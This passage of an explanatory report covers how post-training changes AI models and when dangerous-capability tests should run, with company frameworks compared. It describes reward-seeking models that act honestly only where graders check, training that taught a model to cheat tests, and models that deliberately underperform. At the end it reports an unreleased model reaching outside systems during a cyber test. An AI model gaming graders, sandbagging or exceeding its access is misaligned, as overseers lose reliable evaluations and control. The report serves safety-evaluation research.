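The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the later versions also followed the grader's preferences more on minor points of programming style, though the strength of this trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and the company's leadership, the model's choices changed comparatively little during training. In a separate model, gpt-oss-120b, training that taught it to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 points to 86.

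These figures come from unfinished versions of one company's model, so they do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the experiment on an open model, using versions of Olmo 3 from before and after its reward training, and did not find the effect. That was a small project by one person on a course, but it suggests that reward training does not always have this result. The amount and variety of the training may matter.

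In theory, training on a wider variety of tasks should favour reward-seeking, the habit of working out what the grader will reward. This habit can be reinforced in every kind of task, while a specialised trick is reinforced only in the kind where it works. If a developer spreads 10,000 updates evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick gets 100 updates and the habit could get all 10,000. The habit can therefore start out much rarer than the tricks and still overtake them. *Physics of RL* finds this pattern in a simple mathematical model, where enough variety makes up for a low starting probability of reward-seeking.

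Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, including reward-seeking. Both arguments depend on reward-seeking carrying over from one kind of task to another, which is more likely if the model reasons explicitly about graders in all of them. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is only one of several motives that would score well in training, and that none is certain to arise.

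If these predictions hold, they are a problem for developers, who vary the training tasks to produce skills that work everywhere. They also complicate alignment training. A reward-seeking model rewarded for honesty will behave honestly wherever it expects a grader to value honesty, as the late version of o3 mostly did. Its scores on alignment tests would improve, but it might behave differently where it thought no one was checking or where the grader was easy to fool.

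### What to report when calling a step "alignment"

Since the word does not tell outsiders what a training step did, a developer who uses it should publish the following.

- **What earned the reward or served as a good example.** "Preference training" could mean that people chose the politer answer or that a program chose the correct one.
- **A control run.** This should have the same starting model and the same computing, without the alignment data, as in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment.
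- **Ability with and without the step.** Exams are not enough. The tests should include long tasks and tools, and should allow many attempts as well as one, because training can change these results in different directions.
- **How closely each safety benchmark tracks general capability.** Ren and colleagues recommend this for every new safety evaluation. If the correlation is high, a better score is weak evidence of a safer model unless the control run shows no matching gain in ability.
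- **Changes nobody aimed for.** These include sycophancy, refusals of harmless requests, and how far the model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader wants.

With this information, outsiders could judge whether the step was neutral for that model, but not whether publishing the method would speed up the field. To judge that, the developer would have to estimate how much the method lowers the cost of building a better product and how soon competitors would have found the method themselves.

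## What do dangerous-capability tests miss when they are run before tuning is finished?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model is able to cause serious harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or develop a biological weapon. Developers use the results to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. But developers often keep training a model after the test, and anyone can train it further if its weights become public.

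A model can look less dangerous than it is both before and after tuning. Before tuning, it may fail a test because it doesn't follow instructions or loses track of a long task. In METR's agent tests, for instance, tuning raised GPT-4's success rate about sixfold. After full tuning, a model may fail because it refuses to help or holds back. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model that OpenAI was about to release with public weights, scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. After the researchers trained it to comply and to do better at biology, it scored above the 20% they used as an expert baseline.

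Both problems lower the score, so they can't offset each other. A developer who gets low scores from a base model and from its fully tuned version may still have missed a dangerous ability.

### Should developers test the base model?

In 2024, people working on AI safety argued about whether to run dangerous-capability tests on base models, partly because Google DeepMind was testing its tuned models instead. Supporters of base-model tests feared that RLHF teaches a model to stop showing an ability it still has.

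They compared this to a chess program whose trainer rewards it for playing close games but punishes it for winning. The program might become very strong, since losing narrowly takes skill, and still never win a game. Anyone who judged it by its wins would badly underestimate it. Testing the program before this training would reveal its initial skill but not any skill it gained from it.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, replied that training usually improves the abilities that matter most, because developers want their models to be good at programming and agent work and train them for it. He cited METR's GPT-4 results and expected base models to keep doing worse on large, open-ended tasks, even with much better prompts. He accepted that a tuned model might refuse or hold back on plainly harmful tasks, but thought a small amount of fine-tuning would probably prevent this.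 He therefore recommended testing a helpful-only model, which has had no training to refuse.

The person who had proposed base-model tests agreed that a helpful-only model could score much higher, but was uneasy about anyone training one. Another participant argued that base models perform best in the formats they saw in pretraining. For example, most chess games in the training data are in a standard notation, so a base model may play better by continuing a game in that notation than by discussing moves in a chat.

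Greenblatt has the stronger case for long tasks, where a base model's failures are weak evidence of what a tuned version could do. Testing a base model is more reasonable for factual knowledge, as long as the prompt contains worked examples. With such prompts, GPT-4's average exam score hardly changed after tuning.

Base models are also worth testing on tasks where many attempts are practical and a program can check them. Reward training can make rare solutions disappear, so a base model given hundreds of attempts may solve problems that its tuned version no longer solves. A helpful-only model gives a better estimate of what most attackers could do, but an attacker with the base weights and plenty of computing power might be able to do more.

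### The versions of GPT-4 that outsiders tested

Outside testers could not always choose which version of a model to test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, test whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself to other computers. The testers received early versions of the model, could not fine-tune them, and did not have access to the final version before its release.

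The testers found early versions of the model ineffective at copying themselves autonomously. According to OpenAI's system card, the released model had improvements relevant to the early versions' weaknesses, including a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once). The finding was reassuring about the early versions, but the public received a more capable model, and the testers could not find out how much fine-tuning would have added.

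### Reporting results before and after safeguards

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the non-profit FAR.AI argue that companies should test each model both with and without its safeguards, because one set of results is not enough. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses nothing and is at least as capable as the released model on uncontroversial tasks. A base model doesn't meet this definition, since it is usually much worse at following instructions. Companies often train for helpfulness and refusal at the same time, so a pre-mitigation model may not exist until they make a helpful-only model for testing.

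The test without safeguards estimates the harm someone could do after getting around them by finding a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the refusals), fine-tuning the model or stealing its weights. The test with safeguards estimates how well the safeguards work. Bowen and colleagues explain what each combination of results implies.

| Without safeguards | With safeguards | What follows |
|---|---|---|
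| No dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | Probably safe to release, even with public weights |
| No dangerous ability found | Often complies | May be safe for now, but a more capable successor will need better safeguards |
| Dangerous ability found | Refuses reliably | May be safe as an online service with restrictions, but the weights must stay private |
| Dangerous ability found | Often complies | Unsafe to deploy in any form until the safeguards improve |

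If a company publishes only the results with safeguards, outsiders can't distinguish the first row from the third. The difference matters to anyone deciding whether the company may release the weights or let customers fine-tune the model.

Bowen and colleagues reviewed what companies had published and found that few reported results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for its reasoning model o1. Anthropic tested a "low-refusal" version of its Claude 3 and 3.5 models, but did not report how often that version refused or give results with safeguards. Google published only results with safeguards for Gemini 1.5, although it let customers fine-tune two versions of that model without restricting the data they used. Meta summed up its tests of Llama 3.1 for chemical and biological risks in one sentence. Independent evaluators, including METR and the British government's AI institute,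 mostly tested models with their safeguards on, perhaps because companies gave them no other versions.

In the scheme's first column, "no dangerous ability found" may mean only that the company did a poor job of bringing the ability out, for example by testing an early version that had not yet learned to use tools. Bowen and colleagues acknowledge that such results set only a lower bound on the risk. They also accept that some details are too dangerous to publish, and propose that companies share these with government bodies.

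### OpenAI's attempt to make its own model dangerous

The most informative test for a model with public weights is to do what an attacker would do. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI did this with gpt-oss-120b before its release. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, a good reinforcement learning system and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

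They first removed the refusals with more reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. The refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly zero, and the model's score on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, held up. Refusal training alone therefore gave little protection against someone with these resources.

The researchers then used rewards to make the model as capable as possible in biology, training it on biology questions and on using a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many of the tests, partly because it had stopped refusing and partly because it had become more capable. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. On OpenAI's own biology tests, it scored lower than a helpful-only version of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on all but one, where it scored one point higher. On four tests run with SecureBio,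 a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3.

For cybersecurity, they trained another version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text. This helped much less. The score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated computer networks, where a model has to chain many steps, none of the models succeeded without hints.

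The two results differ because most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser, while in cybersecurity the original model had never refused and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. It failed mostly because it was a mediocre agent that misjudged time limits, gave up on promising approaches and made mistakes with its tools. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on agent work, so a short extra round of training on security puzzles did little to correct these faults.

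The study provides only limited evidence about testing a model early, because the researchers started from a nearly finished model, after most of the training that turns a base model into an agent. The small gain in cybersecurity shows that their methods could add little at that stage. A similar experiment on a model halfway through post-training could have a very different result.

By fitting a curve to the model's results, Wallace and colleagues also estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional challenges at least once. An attacker searching public code for weaknesses could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live system probably could not.

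OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such tests, concluded that even this training did not bring the model to the level OpenAI calls High. In biology, High means a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The researchers say a real attacker might do better than they did, because they used fairly little training data and simple scaffolds, and did not try more pretraining, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. A model might also deliberately underperform during such training. Jang, Falck and colleagues demonstrated this in *Exploration Hacking* (2026) with models they had trained to do so.

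### Leaving a margin for later improvements

Most developers can't run a study like OpenAI's on every unfinished version of a model, but they can act before the model reaches the level they consider dangerous, leaving a margin for later improvements. To set that margin, they need to know how much those improvements might add to the model's capabilities.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, propose a common unit for this, the compute-equivalent gain. It is the factor by which a developer would have to increase a model's training compute to get the same improvement in performance:

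compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

*C* is the compute used to train the model, and *C*′ is the compute that would produce an equally good model without the enhancement. An enhancement can be fine-tuning, a tool, a prompting method or a scaffold.

On three tests, one of truthfulness and two of summarising, the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights did better than GPT-3 with 175 billion. OpenAI had pretrained both sizes on 300 billion tokens, so pretraining compute was roughly proportional to the number of weights, and the larger model used about 135 times as much. Tuning therefore improved results on these tests more than that increase in compute did.

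On many other language tests, the same tuning brought no gain. On following instructions, as judged by human raters, the estimated gain is over 3,900-fold, but OpenAI had trained the model specifically to do this. So the gain from one technique depends heavily on the task. Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed were worth more than a fivefold increase in compute on some benchmark, and several were worth more than twentyfold. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining.

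To turn such a figure into a safety margin, a developer also has to know how quickly the dangerous ability grows with compute. Suppose each tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to a model's score on a test of cyberattacks. An enhancement equivalent to 5 times the compute would then add 10 × log₁₀ 5, or about 7 points, and one equivalent to 20 times the compute would add about 13. A developer that considers a model dangerous at 50 points would have to act at 37 to allow for the larger enhancement.

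This calculation relies on results from other studies, because Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the researchers behind those studies may have chosen benchmarks that made the enhancement look better. Gains probably don't multiply when a developer combines several enhancements, but nobody had measured how they combine. A very high figure can also mean that extra compute hardly helps on that test, rather than that the enhancement is powerful. For some agent tasks the unit has no meaning, because no model of any size could do them without a scaffold to carry out its actions.

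Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers test with the best enhancements available and still treat the result as a lower bound. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example of a safety margin. Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a warning level as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, so this rule would detect an ability long before it became reliable.

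### Forecasting from small fine-tuning runs

A margin leaves room for improvement but does not predict it. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) tried to predict when an ability would first appear in larger models, using only small models that did no better than chance. They found that fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models, and more fine-tuning data extends this to even weaker ones.

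They described this with two formulas:

score = *A* × max(*E* − *L*, 0) + *B*

*E*(*D*) = *k* × (log *D*)^α + *C*

*L* is the model's pretraining loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text. *B* is the score from guessing. The score stays at *B* until the loss falls below *E*, then rises in a straight line with slope *A* as the loss keeps falling. The second formula describes how *E* depends on *D*, the number of fine-tuning examples. The terms *k*, α and *C* are constants.

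The researchers fine-tuned many saved versions of a three-billion-weight model on different amounts of data and fitted the formula's constants to the results. They then set *D* to the small number of examples that would fit in a prompt. The formula gave the loss at which a model should begin to show the ability from a prompt alone.

They checked the predictions against models with 7 and 13 billion weights on four standard tests, including GSM8K, and all four predictions were close. They also left out their better small models to measure how early they could have predicted each ability. On GSM8K and a broad test of knowledge, they could predict it from models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed for it to appear. On the other two tests, they needed models trained with about half that compute.

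They also used the formula to forecast that a Llama 2 model would begin to solve problems in APPS, a hard programming test, at about 325 billion weights, with a likely range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this at the time. Meta's Llama 2 models had up to 70 billion weights and solved almost none of the problems.

A factor of four gives a safety evaluator little warning. Snell and colleagues compare it with the roughly thousandfold range over which OpenAI had forecast abilities that its models already showed to some degree. The method also needs a good set of training examples, which may not exist for a dangerous task and may be dangerous to create. It could work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills. It forecasts what larger models will do when prompted, so it doesn't directly show how much further tuning would improve the model under test. But the main finding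 is still relevant to that question, because a model that does no better than guessing may do much better after tuning on a few hundred examples. A developer who wants to rule out an ability should therefore at least try a small fine-tuning run.

### Predicting what rewards will add

Before reward training, a developer can look for signs of how much it will change the model. Several studies found that the current score, the most obvious sign, predicts this change poorly.

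Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, gave hundreds of models different amounts and kinds of SFT, followed by the same sort of reward training on maths. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, the scores after SFT accounted for only 43% of the variation in the final scores. The relationship was sometimes reversed. SFT greatly improved Qwen3-4B-Base's scores, but the more SFT the model had, the worse it did after reward training.

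Two other measurements predicted the outcome better. One was pass@k at a large *k*, which makes sense because GRPO turns occasional successes into reliable ones. The other was the model's loss on reasoning examples held out of its training. If this loss had begun to rise, the model was fitting its SFT examples too closely and would gain less from rewards. At best, these measurements doubled the accuracy of the predictions.

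*RL Starts before RL* (2026) compares a starting model with a copy that was first trained through on-policy distillation, in which a teacher scores the tokens of the student's own attempts. Before reward training, the copy scored 24.2% on AIME 2024 and the original scored 24.9%. After the same reward training, the copy scored 57.7% and the original 47.4%. A tester who saw only the earlier scores would have had no reason to expect that both would roughly double, or that the copy would end up ten points ahead.

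Bansal and colleagues also found that early pretraining checkpoints with higher pass@k generally scored higher after reward training. Shen and colleagues' formula for chess and Qu's separate tests of steps and complete solutions are other ways to predict the gain. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) adds the variety of a model's outputs as another predictor, since models that have lost variety through too much earlier training tend to gain less from GRPO.

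Predicting which individual problems a model will learn to solve is harder. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) tests several predictors on two base models. The best predictor was another tuned version of the same base model, because separate training runs tend to improve performance on the same problems. Its correlation with the new run's gains was only 0.37 for one base model and 0.28 for the other. The best predictor taken from the base models had correlations of 0.28 and 0.16.

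These studies suggest that when a developer tests an unfinished model on dangerous tasks whose answers a program can check, it should record how many the model completes at least once in a few hundred attempts, as well as how many it completes on the first. With more reward training, the model is most likely to become reliable at the tasks it completes only occasionally. If the developer has already tuned an earlier version of the same base model, the tasks on which that version improved are a rough guide to where the next one will improve. But the experiments mostly used maths problems and fairly small models, and a few hundred attempts at a long agent task may cost too much. None of these predictors is accurate enough to justify skipping a test of the finished model.

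### Why public weights are the hardest case

A company that offers a model only as an online service can still respond if its tests underestimated the model's dangerous capabilities. It can watch how customers use the model, tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. It can do none of these things once it has published the weights or, for stolen copies, once thieves have taken them.

The test therefore has to cover everything that anyone might later do with the model. OpenAI accepts this in its model card and calls for tests of the changes that a malicious party could feasibly make, including fine-tuning. But the number of feasible changes keeps growing, because people will invent better scaffolds and training methods after the release and apply them to the old weights. Eli and Joel, who studied this for the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate how quickly such enhancements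 improve and concluded that the data were too limited for a good forecast.

Cheap fine-tuning also makes the problem harder for governments. Few organisations can afford to pretrain a leading model, so a government could in principle track the large collections of chips that pretraining needs. Davidson and colleagues point out that tracking chips would miss someone who improves an existing model at a small fraction of the cost.

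Developers often argue that their model adds little to what other public models already offer. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI found that on most of their biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. They had not given the other models the same malicious training, so they probably underestimated what attackers could do with those models. They also warn that such comparisons can miss a gradual increase in risk, because a series of releases can reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

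### What the companies' frameworks and the EU code require

The leading companies have written frameworks describing how they test for severe risks, and the European Union has a code of practice for developers of the most capable models. These documents differ in how they handle the timing of tests.

The newest policy is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026. It commits Anthropic to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models it has released and some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner if it releases a model that it judges significantly more capable than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research.

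The rules on these reports do not specify which version of a model Anthropic must test, such as a helpful-only one, and they set no numerical margin. After further tuning, Anthropic needs a new analysis only if it judges the resulting model significantly more capable or more dangerous. Anthropic says it cannot yet say in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

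Earlier versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* were more specific. From October 2024, the policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. The May 2025 version let the company release a model with existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy also committed Anthropic to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that one company's pause might leave less careful developers in the lead.

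The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to Greenblatt's advice. OpenAI commits to testing a version of the model that almost never refuses on these tests, using the best scaffolds available, and to adding fine-tuning if it plans to release the weights. It treats the result of any single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as a lower bound, but does not specify how much margin to allow above it. It combines automated tests with less frequent, more thorough ones, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that its Safety Advisory Group reviews a report on safeguards alongside the one on capabilities, so the company at least considers both of the results that Bowen and colleagues asked for.

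Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had the most explicit testing schedule. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Its February 2025 revision replaced these intervals with alert thresholds, which the company sets low enough that a model should trigger one before it can reach a dangerous level between tests.

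The second draft of the EU code, which Bowen and colleagues discuss, would have required developers to compare a model's risk with and without safeguards. Developers who sign the final code of July 2025 agree to run lighter tests at set points during development, and to update their report to the EU's AI Office if further post-training, new tools or more computing power per answer undermine their earlier conclusions. They must also include a safety margin that allows for abilities the tests failed to bring out and for later improvements.

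| Rules | Version to test | What leads to a new test or analysis | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not specified | Three to six months passing, or a significantly more capable or riskier model | No figure |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | One that almost never refuses | A new or updated release that might reach a threshold | No figure, but results count as a lower bound |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Its most powerful models, with suitable scaffolds | Regular intervals, or an exceptional rise in capability | Alert thresholds below the danger level |
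| EU code, July 2025 | The model with its abilities brought out by the best current methods | Set points in development, or changes that undermine the last report | Required, with the size left to the developer |

None of these rules gives a formula for estimating how much capability further tuning might add, so each developer has to judge the margin for itself. They also don't settle how closely the tested version must match the released one. Even in its unusually thorough study of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested a nearly final version, whose scores are not exactly comparable with the released model's.

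Tests tied to a release can also come too late, because a model may become dangerous while it is still in training. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had gained access to outside systems during an internal cybersecurity test. The company paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, and began preparing another version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).
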